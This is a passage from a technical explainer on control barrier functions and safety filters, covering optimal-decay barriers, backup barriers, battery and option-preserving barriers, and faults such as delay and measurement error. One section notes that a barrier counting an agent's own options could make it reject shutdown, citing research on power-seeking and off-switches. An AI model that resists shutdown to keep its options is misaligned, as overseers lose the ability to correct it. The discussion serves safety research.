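Zeng and colleagues proved that this program always has a solution while h is positive. They tested it on a simulated car approaching a slower one from 100 metres behind, with braking limited to a quarter of gravitational acceleration. The ordinary program became unsolvable when the car started at 30 or 32 metres per second, but the optimal-decay version did not. However, having a solution now does not guarantee one later. In the run that started at 32 metres per second, a much lower penalty on ω let the car approach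 too fast. It broke its distance rule after about 4 seconds, and no value of ω can help once h is zero.

Four years later, *On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gave conditions under which safety does hold. The multiplier must never be negative, and the controller must vary continuously with the state. The drift alone must also make h rise at every point on the edge of the safe set where the input has no effect on h. An ordinary control barrier function must meet a similar condition at every state where the input has no effect, including those deep inside the set.

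The object that must stay between −1 and +1 on a line fails the ordinary test at the centre for every α. It passes the optimal-decay version because the centre is far from the edge.

Ong and colleagues then simulated a satellite orbiting a body about 310 metres in radius. The satellite had to stay between 1.8 and 2.2 radii from the body's centre, and the input loses its effect in the middle of this band, as it does for the object on the line. The nominal controller applied no thrust, so all the thrust came from the filter. The satellite stayed inside the band for two simulated days with both of the functions they tried. The optimal-decay high-order function used smoother and much weaker thrust than the optimal-decay version of their rectified function. They reported only one starting point, and the simulation had no disturbances. What they call their main limitation is that the proofs assume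 the input can be as large as necessary, whereas engineers first used the technique because real inputs are limited.

An optimal-decay filter does not guarantee the bound h(t) ≥ h(0)·exp(−kt). Inside the safe set, ω can take any value, so the only strict requirement left is Nagumo's, that h must not fall at the edge. The margin will stay at or above zero, but the penalty p only discourages a fast decline. A designer who cares about the speed of the loss can cap ω, which restores an exponential bound with a faster rate, but then there may again be no input that satisfies the condition.

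### Small corrections now, large ones later

The filter minimises the change it makes at the current moment without accounting for the changes it will have to make later, so many authors call it myopic. The tutorial *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the method's practical problems.

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) compares two filters on a simulated small drone flying past two spherical obstacles to a goal. It measures intervention as the squared difference between the filter's command and the nominal one, summed over 90 steps. Over 100 starting points, this total averaged 200.5 for the ordinary filter and 101.3 for the paper's own filter, which uses a neural network to estimate how much intervention each next state will require later. In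 a typical run, the ordinary filter did nothing at first, since the nominal command was acceptable, and later had to correct sharply. The new filter made small corrections immediately, and the drone's closest approach to an obstacle was 22 centimetres instead of 6.

The filter keeps the barrier condition as a strict constraint and uses the network's estimate only as a preference. A badly trained network can therefore waste effort, but it cannot make the filter accept an unsafe command. A filter that planned 15 steps ahead did better still, at 83.8, but took 25 milliseconds per step, compared with 3.3 for the network-guided filter and 0.3 for the ordinary one. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, so the halving may not carry over to unfamiliar surroundings.

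The filter's short-sightedness can also keep a machine from reaching its goal. If a robot heads straight for a target behind a round pillar, the filter may cancel all its forward motion and leave it permanently stuck in front of the pillar. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) calls such resting points undesired equilibria, and notes that a filter can make a stable controller less stable. It proposes tuning the nominal controller, α and the filter's weights together. The weights determine which changes count as small. In a car that can both brake and steer, for example, a heavy weight on steering makes the filter brake instead of steering.

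Krstic answers the criticism mathematically in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021). A controller is inverse optimal if a long-run objective can be found that it maximises. Krstic argues that the ordinary filter lacks this property but gains it when its correction is multiplied by two or more. The objective then rewards distance from the edge and penalises departures from the nominal input over an infinite time.

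Suppose a controller directly sets the speed of a vehicle that is 10 metres from a barrier, with k = 1 per second. If the nominal controller proposes 15 metres per second, the ordinary filter reduces the speed to 10 metres per second, and the doubled correction reduces it to 5. If the proposal is 8 metres per second, neither changes it.

This result only partly answers the complaint. The penalty on departures varies with the state and the proposal in exactly the way needed to make the doubled filter optimal, and the objective is not the total intervention that Autenrieb and colleagues measured. The theorem also ignores input limits. For the car at 50 metres with k = 0.5, doubling the correction would require braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, but the brakes can deliver only 5. *Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems* (2026)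 takes a more direct approach. It starts from a long-run objective, adds a term that grows without limit near the edge, and derives a filter from that.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a controller trained with the filter in place can still eventually reach the best safe performance if the filter is permissive enough. *FAITH* (2026) argues that minimising the change to the action does not optimise task performance. The two claims are compatible because *FAITH* is about a fixed nominal controller that is filtered afterwards. However, a filter with a small k may not be permissive enough for the theorem to apply.

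### Several constraints at once

Most machines have more than one danger to avoid. Each danger gets its own barrier function and its own α, and adds one linear inequality to the program. If a controller without jumps satisfies all the conditions at once, the system stays in all the safe sets. Engineers often add a condition for progress towards a goal as well, but with a slack variable, which lets the program violate that condition for a penalty. In the standard program that Garg and colleagues describe, only the goal condition has slack, so the program relaxes that condition when it conflicts with safety.

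*Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) shows that the projection formula extends to any number of constraints. At the best input, some constraints are tight, meaning they hold with equality, and the others have no effect. For a given set of tight constraints, a formula gives the input. The number of possible sets doubles with every added constraint, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. The paper's method keeps using one formula until a simple test shows that the set of tight constraints has changed, and only then runs a solver. This helps in aircraft, where engineers would otherwise have to certify the solver for every flight condition, and in reinforcement learning, where thousands of simulations may need a filtered action at the same time.

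Another approach is to merge the barrier functions into one. The smallest of the margins would be the natural choice, but it has a kink wherever two margins are equal. A common smooth substitute is

h = −(1/κ)·ln(exp(−κh₁) + exp(−κh₂) + …)

With N margins, this value is below the smallest margin by at most ln(N)/κ, so the merged safe set always lies inside the true one. A larger κ gives a closer fit. For margins of 10 and 12 metres, κ = 1 per metre gives 9.9 metres, while κ = 0.1 per metre gives 4.0 metres. But a large κ also makes h bend sharply where the margins are nearly equal, which can make the filter's commands change abruptly.

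Mestres and colleagues note that merging can shrink the safe set and does not guarantee that the program has a solution. This is because the rate of change of the merged h is a weighted average of the individual rates, with most of the weight on the smallest margins. If a robot in a narrow corridor is equally close to both walls, moving left helps one margin exactly as much as it hurts the other, so the input has no effect on h. Merging also allows one margin to shrink faster than its own α would have allowed, provided another one grows. This is a problem if the first margin protects against a permanent loss and the second against a dented bumper.

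### When no input satisfies every constraint

Two barrier functions can each be valid and still conflict. Suppose the barrier function for the wall requires the car to brake at 3.75 metres per second squared or more, but a lorry close behind will hit the car if it brakes at more than 3. The program then has no solution. Kim points out that the filter is undefined at such a state, so the proof of safety does not apply. The software will still send some command to the brakes, and the designer must choose that command beforehand. Sending zero would be a bad default here because the car would coast into the wall, and repeating the last command would also be a bad default.

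The mildest remedy is to relax one of the rate limits. Raising k for the wall from 0.5 to 1 reduces the required braking to 2.5, so both conditions can hold. An optimal-decay filter makes this change automatically, but it only works while some margin remains.

If that fails, the program can add slack to a safety condition and return the input that violates it least. Kim would call the result safety-informed rather than safe, because a penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. This may still be the best option in an emergency. By penalizing permanent losses more heavily, a designer can also make the program accept a repairable loss before a permanent one. The filter can instead switch to a backup policy, such as braking to a stop, but it must predict the conflict early enough to switch while the backup still works.

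Designers can also rule out conflicts in advance over a limited range of states. *SC3BF* gives a formula for a decay rate at which its program always has a solution. The formula is cautious because it combines the worst drift with the weakest effect of the input, even if the two never occur together. The paper also gives a numerical procedure that can certify larger rates at every state in a chosen region, not just sampled ones.

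Without such a check, a filter can help considerably but still fail often. Kim trained a simulated robot to cross a crowd of 20 moving obstacles and ran 500 trials. The robot collided in 19.4 per cent of trials without a filter and in 10.8 per cent when a quadratic program filtered its actions. When it was trained with a penalty for breaking the barrier condition but ran without a filter, it collided in 15.6 per cent. Kim attributes the remaining collisions to causes including constraints that became incompatible under the robot's limits and errors from acting in discrete steps.

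### The step-by-step form

A filter that works in steps enforces h(next) ≥ r·h(now), so it has to predict the state that each input would lead to. The program can then lose its simple form. The input u enters dh/dt linearly because dh/dt depends only on the slope of h at the present state, but h(next) depends on the whole shape of h between the two states. For the car, the next speed is v + u·Δt and h contains the square of the speed, so the condition contains u². The acceptable inputs still form a single unbroken range, which a solver can handle.

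Obstacles cause more trouble because they can make the set of acceptable inputs non-convex, meaning that it contains two inputs but not everything between them. For example, if a robot is about to reach a pillar and the time step is long enough to carry it past, it can swerve left or right, but the average of the two commands leads straight into the pillar. On a non-convex set, a solver may return the left swerve when the right one was the smaller change, or report that no acceptable input exists when one does.

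Some designers avoid this by choosing h and the model so that the condition is linear in u. This holds if h is linear in the next state and the next state is linear in u. Autenrieb and colleagues did this for their drone. In their model, the present velocity alone determines the next position, and the command changes only the next velocity. Their barrier function is the clearance from the obstacle plus 0.6 seconds times the drone's speed away from it. Since the present velocity already fixes the next position, the next value of this sum is linear in the command. The filter can therefore require the drone to keep at least 80 per cent of its margin at each step without approximating the barrier condition.

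## Writing barriers that keep future options open

So far h has mostly been a distance, such as metres to a wall. A designer worried about permanent losses may want h to measure what the system can still do.

The term "optionality-preserving control barrier function" does not seem to have a single established definition. Beaver's paper has the closest title, but its barrier function maximises the set of actions allowed now rather than future ones, and at the edge of the safe set it allows only full braking. Other methods do protect future options, under different names, and they differ in what must be preserved.

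| What must survive | Barrier function h | Status |
|---|---|---|
| At least one safe future | Margin to the edge of the viability kernel | Published as a control barrier function |
| A particular way back | Smallest margin along a predicted return path, or the energy left after the trip home | Published as a control barrier function |
| A quantity of options | O(x) − O_min | A construction that combines the barrier condition with option measures from other work |

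### One safe future

The least demanding goal is to stay inside the viability kernel, and reachability analysis computes a suitable h for this directly. Massiani and colleagues instead derive h from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A value function gives the total future reward obtainable from each state. If the penalty for failure is large enough, every viable state has a higher value than every state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, if viable states have values of at least 20 and the others at most −50, any threshold between those numbers separates the two groups. Massiani and colleagues show that, in continuous time and under some conditions, the value function minus such a threshold is a control barrier function for the viability kernel.

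This is the closest published formulation to O(x) − O_min, since it also subtracts a floor from a quantity that describes the future. But here the quantity is reward, and the floor only marks where survival ends.

The viability kernel includes every state with at least one safe future, even if that future isn't worth much. A robot that has locked itself in an empty room with a charger is inside the kernel, and so is the spaceship that can hover in its lowest safe state but never climb again.

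### A way back

A backup control barrier function protects a specific escape. The designer chooses a backup policy, a backup set in which that policy can keep the system for ever, and a prediction time T. A computer then simulates what would happen if the system switched to the backup policy immediately:

h(x) = the smaller of (a) the margin inside the backup set after T seconds and (b) the smallest margin to failure on the way there

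If h is zero or more, the system can still get back. *Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2023) proves that a system following the backup policy never leaves the set where h is zero or more. This holds under the input limits because the backup policy uses only allowed inputs.

For the car driving at a wall, the backup policy could be full braking at 5 metres per second squared, and the backup set a standstill short of the wall. If T is long enough for the car to stop, its smallest distance from the wall while braking is d − v²/(2a), the margin derived earlier by hand. If T is only 2 seconds, the car can slow by at most 10 metres per second, so any car going faster than that counts as unsafe, even with a kilometre of empty road ahead. A weaker backup policy also shrinks the set of states counted as safe. At half braking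 strength, the car needs 80 metres to stop from 20 metres per second instead of 40.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) explains that the filter, which doesn't have to follow the backup policy, searches for the input closest to the nominal one that satisfies a barrier condition at each moment along the predicted path. Suppose the computer predicts where the car will be at noon if it brakes from now on. If the car does brake, that prediction stays the same, so the margin at noon does not shrink. Braking, the backup action, therefore satisfies the condition for noon and for any other moment on the path.

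The computer can check only a finite number of moments. Rabiee and Hoagg point out that a longer prediction therefore adds more conditions, which together can be stricter than necessary. They merge the margins into one function, using the same smooth approximation of the minimum that engineers use to merge several barriers. Their controller also shifts gradually to the backup policy as the optimization program gets close to having no solution.

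The designer must require some extra margin because a system that is safe at the sampled moments may be unsafe between them. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second is sampled every 0.1 seconds, it is never more than 0.05 seconds from a sample, so about one extra metre is enough.

Rabiee and Hoagg also allow several backup policies and define h as a smooth version of the largest margin among them. The car could have both braking and swerving as backups, and h would stay positive as long as one of them worked. But the car would then be allowed to use up its room to swerve as long as it could still brake. A designer who wanted two working backups at all times could base h on the second-largest margin instead.

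### The price of a fixed escape

Checking safety along one return path can stop a machine from completing its task. Kim and colleagues simulated a robot with a top speed of 1.5 metres per second that had to drive along a hallway to a goal. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at 3 metres per second. The robot's only refuge on the way was a pocket in the side wall, and its backup policy was to drive there.

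The backup barrier function was compared with two filters that use the same backup policy but no barrier condition. One, model predictive shielding, tests whether the robot could follow the nominal controller for one more time step and then retreat. If not, the robot retreats immediately. The other, gatekeeper, looks for the longest time, up to 10 seconds in this comparison, that the robot could follow the nominal controller and still reach safety afterwards.

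| Filter | Steps with the nominal command unchanged, hallway (%) | Reached the goal | Steps with the nominal command unchanged, motorway (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup barrier function | 28.8 | no | 60.8 |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3 | no | 67.5 |
| gatekeeper | 87.5 | yes | 100 |

With the backup barrier function, the robot returned to the pocket whenever the obstacle came near and never reached the goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once and then drove on. In the motorway test, the car's own lane was clear, but its backup policy was to move to another lane, and there was a moving obstacle in the lane between. The backup barrier function and model predictive shielding made the car change lanes unnecessarily. These averages come from five trials per scenario, so the exact percentages mean little, but the cause is clear enough. All three filters judge safety by whether the backup policy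 works, but only gatekeeper checks whether it would still work if used later.

That permissiveness is a drawback when the loss is permanent. With gatekeeper, a robot may enter a state from which an immediate retreat would fail, provided that a later one would succeed. Until then, its safety depends on the nominal controller doing what the computer predicted. Relying on that prediction is reasonable for a simple controller that a computer can simulate exactly, but much less so for a human driver.

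Other methods keep the barrier function and enlarge the set of states from which the system can return. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* uses one controller to reach the backup set and another to stay there, so the designer doesn't need a single controller that does both well. Uzun and Daş (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion*, store regions along return paths that the computer has already verified. A new prediction only has to end in a stored region, from which a known chain leads back to the backup set.

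This solves the problem of the car with a 2-second prediction. Once the computer has stored that a car at 10 metres per second with enough room can stop, it needs to predict only the 2 seconds of braking from 20 to 10. The whole stop takes 4 seconds, but no prediction covers more than 2. Uzun and Daş prove that the system stays safe as the computer adds regions, and that it reaches the backup set in finite time from every stored region. In their simulation, a drone completed its task safely with a shorter prediction time than the standard method used.

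### Getting back to a charger

A battery-powered robot needs a way back to its charger. Notomista and Egerstedt (2019), in *Persistification of Robotic Tasks*, tested a battery barrier on seven small wheeled robots that had to spread out and monitor an area of 4.5 by 3.5 metres, with wireless chargers along one edge. Their barrier function is

h = (E_full − E)·(E − E_min)

where E is the energy in the battery. It is positive between the lower and upper limits and zero at both. The measured battery levels of all seven robots stayed between the limits, though the robots covered the area less well while some of them were charging.

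This formula includes the distance to the charger only indirectly, through a model in which a battery charges wherever a field, such as sunlight or closeness to a charging station, is strong enough. As the battery runs down, the filter moves the robot toward a stronger field. Far from any station the field may be almost flat, so moving has little effect on the condition. This hardly matters in a small test area, but in a large one a robot could have a high h and still be too far away to get back.

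The survey by Ames and colleagues contains a formula that includes the trip:

h = E − E_min − (energy needed to reach a charger from here)

Suppose a robot uses one unit of energy per metre, has 80 units left, must arrive with at least 10 and is 60 metres from the charger. Then h = 80 − 10 − 60 = 10. If the robot drives one metre away from the charger, it spends a unit and needs one more unit to get back, so h falls by 2. If it drives one metre towards the charger, it spends a unit but needs one less to get back, so h doesn't change. Heading home is therefore a fallback that is always available, as full braking was for the car. Standing still is not a safe fallback, because the electronics keep draining the battery while the robot gets no closer to the charger.

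The energy needed depends on speed as well as distance. Fouad, Varadharajan and Beltrame (2023), in *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions*, model the power a robot uses at speed v as m₀ + m₁v + m₂v², where m₀ is the power it draws while stationary. Dividing by v gives the energy per metre, which is lowest at v = √(m₀/m₂). A robot that returns slowly to save its battery may therefore use more energy than one that returns faster.

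Fouad and colleagues wanted the guarantee to hold in places the robot had not mapped, such as tunnels. A path planner regularly plans a route back through the area explored so far, and the barrier keeps enough energy in reserve for that route. They tested the method in simulation and on a real rover. They assume obstacles do not move. If a door closed behind the robot, the route home would suddenly get longer, and h could drop below zero however carefully the robot had driven.

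### A quantity of options

A designer who wants more than one way out can choose a measure O of the options still open and a floor O_min below which it must never fall:

h(x) = O(x) − O_min

Suppose a seed bank holds 100 varieties of wheat that no longer grow anywhere else. Each variety is an option that farmers lose for good once someone uses its last seeds. The owners set a floor of 40 varieties and a retained fraction of r = 0.9 per year. The number of varieties above the floor, h, starts at 60. After a year h must be at least 54, so the manager may use up at most 6 varieties. After ten years h must be at least 60 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 20.9, so at least 61 varieties must remain.

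Varieties come in whole numbers, which makes the rule somewhat stricter. The table assumes that each year the manager uses up as many varieties as the condition allows.

| Years | Varieties guaranteed by the formula | Varieties left if only whole ones can go |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 94 | 94 |
| 5 | 75.4 | 77 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 64 |
| 22 | 45.9 | 49 |
| Long run | 40 | 49 |

At 49 varieties h is 9, and next year it must be at least 8.1. Losing one more variety would lower h to 8, so losses stop at 49, nine above the floor. In general, a manager may destroy m options in one step only if h is at least m/(1 − r), which here is 10m. Destroying ten varieties in one year would require an h of 100, so it is never allowed, although 51 varieties may be lost a few at a time.

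The barrier condition therefore allows some loss, but slows it and stops it at or above the floor. If nobody can recreate a variety, h never recovers, and every loss the condition permits is permanent. The rate limit gives the owners time to object. Without it, the manager could use up 60 varieties in an afternoon. An owner who wants to lose nothing must set r = 1, and then the manager can never use up a variety for any purpose.

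The condition also requires that an action that destroys nothing is always available. For the seed bank, that action is to leave the seeds in the freezer. Suppose instead that the seeds age and three varieties die each year whatever the manager does. The condition allows a loss of three only while h is at least 30, which means at least 70 varieties remain. Below that number no action satisfies the condition, so h is not a valid control barrier function, even though the collection is still well above its floor. h could become valid if the manager could grow fresh seed from the old in time. Doing nothing isn't safe for many real options, such as a job offer with a deadline, because they also expire.

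### Measuring the options

The simplest choice for O is the number of states the system can still reach. It should include only viable states, because a car that can no longer stop in time may still reach many positions before it crashes. Heim and colleagues count viable actions instead, which gives a count of one for the spaceship in its lowest safe state.

Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens to it:

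empowerment(x) = the largest possible I(next n actions; state after n steps)

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity provides about another, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's actions. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct states the agent can reach in n steps.

The choice of O affects the permitted rate of loss even when the floor and r stay the same. If the seed bank used a logarithm to measure its options in bits, 100 varieties would be 6.64 bits and the floor of 40 would be 5.32. With r = 0.9, the manager could then use up 8 varieties in the first year instead of 6.

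Two further measures come from research on side effects, the damage an AI agent does because nobody told it what to leave alone. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability in 2018. It compares the actual state x with a baseline x′, for instance the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing:

d(x; x′) = (1/N)·Σ max(0, R(x′; s) − R(x; s))

The sum runs over all N possible states s, and R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent's action puts 10 out of 100 states permanently out of reach, and all 10 were easy to reach before, d is 0.1. States that have become easier to reach don't offset this.

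Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. It uses a set of auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the agent's task, and measures how well the agent could still pursue each one:

penalty(x, u) = Σ |Qᵢ(x, u) − Qᵢ(x, ∅)|

Qᵢ(x, u) is the total reward the agent could collect for goal i after taking action u, and ∅ means doing nothing. The published version also divides the sum by a scaling term. Because of the absolute value, the penalty increases whether the agent becomes more or less able to pursue a goal.

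The choice of baseline matters when options expire on their own. If three varieties would have died anyway, relative reachability measured against inaction does not count them against the agent, but the seed bank's O still falls by three. A barrier could limit only the losses that the agent causes, and the agent would then always have an action that causes none. But such a barrier would no longer guarantee that 40 varieties remain.

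### Penalties and constraints

Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues multiply these measures by a weight β and subtract the result from the agent's reward. If β is 50, an action with a relative reachability of 0.1 reduces the reward by 5. An agent that can gain 6 by taking that action will take it. If it gets similar opportunities, it may eventually give up everything, because the penalty subtracts only 0.5 for each 1% of states lost. A barrier is a constraint, so no reward makes it acceptable to go below the floor.

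Massiani and colleagues proved that if the penalty for failure is large enough, an agent that maximises its reward behaves as well and as safely as one that must obey the constraint. But it is hard to know how large the penalty must be. *Viability of Future Actions* notes that if the agent is penalised only when it fails, the necessary penalty can grow exponentially with the time between the point of no return and the failure. If discounting reduces the weight of later rewards by 10 per cent a step, a failure 20 steps away counts for only 12 per cent of its full penalty.

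A constraint alone gives the agent no reason to avoid losses that don't breach the floor. The seed bank's manager could use up six varieties in the first year for no benefit. A penalty would discourage such waste, so a designer might penalize every loss and also use a barrier to limit the rate of loss and enforce the floor.

*Viability of Future Actions* studies another way to favour open futures. Many learning programs give the agent a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its choice of action is, usually to make it explore. The bonus is the entropy multiplied by a weight called the temperature. An agent that must stay safe can choose only among viable actions, and its entropy is highest, at ln n, when it chooses evenly among n of them. This maximum is 1.39 with four viable actions, 1.10 with three and zero with one. The agent adds up these bonuses over its future, so it has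 a reason to avoid states where few safe actions remain.

In a small grid world with a cliff along the bottom edge, agents trained at higher temperatures kept further from the cliff and took longer to reach their target. In another test, the agent controlled a pendulum and received more reward the closer it kept to an angle of 40 degrees, which its motor was too weak to hold. At higher temperatures it settled closer to upright and coped better with random disturbances that had not occurred in training. A simulated hopping robot also became more robust at higher temperatures, but it hopped more slowly and in some cases learned to stand still.

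The paper proves that a higher temperature leads to a higher total entropy, and that a large enough penalty brings the agent arbitrarily close to the constrained behaviour. It shows experimentally, but does not prove, that the agent then copes better with disturbances. The bonus can also work against safety, because for any fixed penalty, a high enough temperature makes the bonus for variety outweigh the penalty for failure.

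This method therefore favours states with more options, but it sets no minimum level of options and no maximum rate of loss. It also counts actions rather than their results. In the grid world, an agent that walks into a border stays where it is, but the move still counts as an available action. At very high temperatures, some agents headed for a top corner, where two of the four actions do nothing. Empowerment measured over a few steps would rate such a corner below the middle of an open grid.

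### Whose options count

If O counts the agent's own options, the barrier may make the agent resist being switched off. An agent that is off can reach nothing, so a shutdown takes O from 100 to zero in one step, when the condition allows a loss of 6. The filter would therefore reject any action that led to shutdown, even if the agent had no wish to survive. In a related result, Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in many simple environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown.

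A barrier could count people's options instead of the agent's. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues proposed an assistant that increases the empowerment of the person it helps, rather than its own. The count would include people's ability to switch the agent off. But if that were one option among a hundred, losing it would barely lower the count, so it needs a barrier of its own.

A designer can also limit how many options the agent gains. The battery formula already sets such a limit, since (O_max − O)·(O − O_min) is positive only between a floor and a ceiling. Attainable utility preservation has a similar effect because it penalises gains. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the off-switch greatly increases what the agent could achieve, and the method penalises that increase. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli included such an off-switch in one of their grid worlds, and the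 agent did not disable it.

When O counts everyone's options together, one group's gains can offset another's losses. A dam may give a town of thousands many new options while a village upstream loses its land, and the total O still goes up. A separate barrier for each group would prevent this, but adding barriers makes it more likely that no action satisfies all of them. The method provides no way to decide how to weigh one group's losses against another's.

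### Which options matter, and what it costs to count them

A count treats all options as equal. The six varieties that the manager is allowed to use up in the first year could include the only ones that resist a common disease. The manager could also breed forty trivial variants of one wheat and then use up far more of the old varieties than the owners intended, because h measures only the total.

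It helps to make O a weighted sum, in which a disease-resistant variety counts as much as ten others, or to give the most valuable varieties their own barriers. Either method requires the designer to make some judgment about what matters, which option measures were supposed to make unnecessary, but the designer needs to know less than for an ordinary goal. The owners can protect the disease-resistant varieties without predicting which of them farmers will want in thirty years.

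The last objection is the amount of computation required. With 10 possible actions per step, there are 10 billion sequences of 10 steps, and a filter would have to estimate O for the result of every action it considers. Relative reachability in its exact form compares every state with every other, which is practical only in small worlds. Attainable utility preservation takes less computation because it needs only as many estimates as there are auxiliary goals. In a follow-up study in 2020, Turner and colleagues found that a single randomly generated goal was enough to reduce side effects in a world based on Conway's Game of Life. Perhaps many goals depend on the same few resources, so that protecting one goal protects others, but nobody has shown that this holds outside such test worlds.

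The rate limit is more sensitive to approximation errors than the floor is. If the filter overestimates next year's number of varieties by five, it may let the manager use up 11 instead of 6. Raising the floor from 40 to 45 would keep the true number above 40 despite errors of that size, but the yearly loss could still exceed its limit. If a neural network estimates O, then h is a learned barrier, and the search for counterexamples must also cover states where the estimate is too high.

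## Testing the guarantee and the faults to look for

The proofs behind control barrier functions assume that the model of the system is right, the filter knows the true state, and the input acts without delay. A filter with a valid h and a program that always has a solution can still fail if one of these assumptions is false. The table lists seven faults to check for before relying on a filter.

| Fault | Assumption it breaks | How it shows |
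|---|---|---|
| Wrong model or disturbance | The equations of motion are exact | h falls faster than the filter predicted |
| Measurement error | The filter knows the true state | The filter's log looks clean, but an independent instrument records violations |
| Held action | The input changes continuously | h drops below zero between samples |
| Delay | The input acts at once | The filter corrects in time, but h keeps falling |
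| Jump | The state moves continuously | h collapses from one reading to the next |
| Deadlock | The goal stays reachable with the filter on | The machine stands still at h = 0 while the filter keeps correcting |
| Wrong quantity | h measures the loss that matters | h stays high while the loss happens |

### Wrong dynamics and disturbances

Suppose the village tank has an unnoticed leak of 2 litres a minute. The operator draws the most that the rule allows with k = 0.1 per minute, so the margin h changes at the rate −0.1h − 2. A margin of 1,000 litres reaches zero after about 39 minutes. If the operator carried on, the tank would settle at 80 litres, well below the level at which the pump burns out.

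A robust control barrier function allows for the worst disturbance in advance. Garg and colleagues assume that the disturbance never exceeds some size w and that h changes by at most l per unit of change in the state. The disturbance can then lower dh/dt by at most l·w, so the condition becomes

dh/dt ≥ −α(h) + l·w

For the tank, l is 1 and w is 2, so the most the operator may draw falls by 2 litres a minute. The village must accept this lower limit even when nothing leaks. Choi and colleagues write the requirement as a game in which some input must satisfy the condition against the worst disturbance. If the leak could exceed 5 litres a minute, no input would satisfy it, because the level would fall even with the tap shut.

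Another approach keeps the original condition and calculates how far a disturbance can push the system past the edge of the safe set. Control engineers call this bounded overshoot input-to-state safety. For the tank, the overshoot is at most w/k, or 20 litres. With k = 1 it would be at most 2 litres, because a larger k strengthens the correction outside the safe set, though it also makes a car brake later. If the loss is permanent, the designer has to move the edge back by the maximum overshoot. With h = x − 120, the level never falls below 100 litres, but the village can't use the 20 litres above that level.

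Both remedies require a bound on the disturbance. Engineers usually get that bound from tests, which cover only the conditions somebody thought to try.

### Errors in the measured state

A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so it has no margin left when it is 40 metres from a wall. If its sensors overestimate the distance by 2 metres and underestimate the speed by 1 metre per second, the filter computes a margin of h = 42 − 36.1 = 5.9 metres.

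Garg and colleagues shrink the safe set by l·ε, where ε is the largest possible error in the estimated state. For this car, that adds about 6 metres of margin at 20 metres per second, and more at higher speeds, where an error in speed changes h more.

*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced the measurement-robust control barrier function, which requires a single input that is safe for every true state consistent with the estimate. This requirement can rule out good options. If a robot can't tell whether a pillar stands slightly to its left or slightly to its right, each swerve is safe in one case and causes a crash in the other, so the robot has to brake. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) combined the idea with backup policies, tested it on a Segway that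 estimated its state with a stereo camera, and found it more robust than the standard method.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the measurement-robust guarantee needs a known bound on the measurement error. A neural network that estimates distances from images may not have such a bound, since its error in an unfamiliar scene can be much larger than in any test.

The bound can also change over time. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) subtracts an error bound ε from h along the predicted backup path and applies the barrier condition to the difference:

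dh/dt − dε/dt ≥ −α(h − ε)

Suppose fog thickens and ε grows by half a metre every second. The usable margin shrinks at the same rate even if the car brakes fully and holds h constant, and a designer who treats ε as fixed will miss this loss.

### Held actions and delay

A computer sets an input and holds it for a fixed time before setting the next. Suppose the tank's operator sets the tap according to the rule and returns 15 minutes later. If the tank has 1,000 litres to spare, the rule permits a draw of 105 litres a minute, for a net loss of 100. The barrier condition holds when the operator sets the tap, but the margin is gone after ten minutes.

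*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2021) adds a controller margin ν to the condition, so that meeting the condition at the sample times also keeps the system safe between them. For the tank to stay above the exponential bound for 15 minutes, its net loss must be at most 52 litres a minute, so ν is 48. If the operator returned every minute, ν would be about 5. More generally, if the slack in the condition can shrink by at most M per second and the controller holds each input for T seconds, a margin of M·T is enough. A larger margin requires stronger control, which the brakes or motors may not be able to deliver.

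*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) uses a step-by-step condition with a constant margin instead. Its guarantee covers the time between samples, and the designer doesn't need to know the relative degree. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) allows small violations and proves that a slightly larger set stays invariant if the error from holding the input is small enough, which a high sampling rate can ensure. As with input-to-state safety, this protects against a permanent loss only if the safe set ends far enough before the point where the loss occurs.

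Delay has a similar effect. If the brakes respond half a second after the command, a car at 20 metres per second travels another 10 metres first. From 50 metres away, that uses up its whole margin. The filter should compute h for the state in which its command will take effect, which for a car holding its speed gives

h = d − v·τ − v²/(2a)

where τ is the delay. The filter must also account for commands that it has already sent but that have not yet acted. The price is 10 metres at this speed, plus an allowance for errors in the prediction, which grow with the delay. If the delay varies, the designer has to plan for the longest one.

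*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) simulates the backup policy with each command held for the full sampling interval, as the computer will carry it out.

At 20 metres per second the car needs 40 metres to stop, plus about 6 for measurement error and 10 for delay, so it has to start braking at least 56 metres from the wall.

### Sudden jumps

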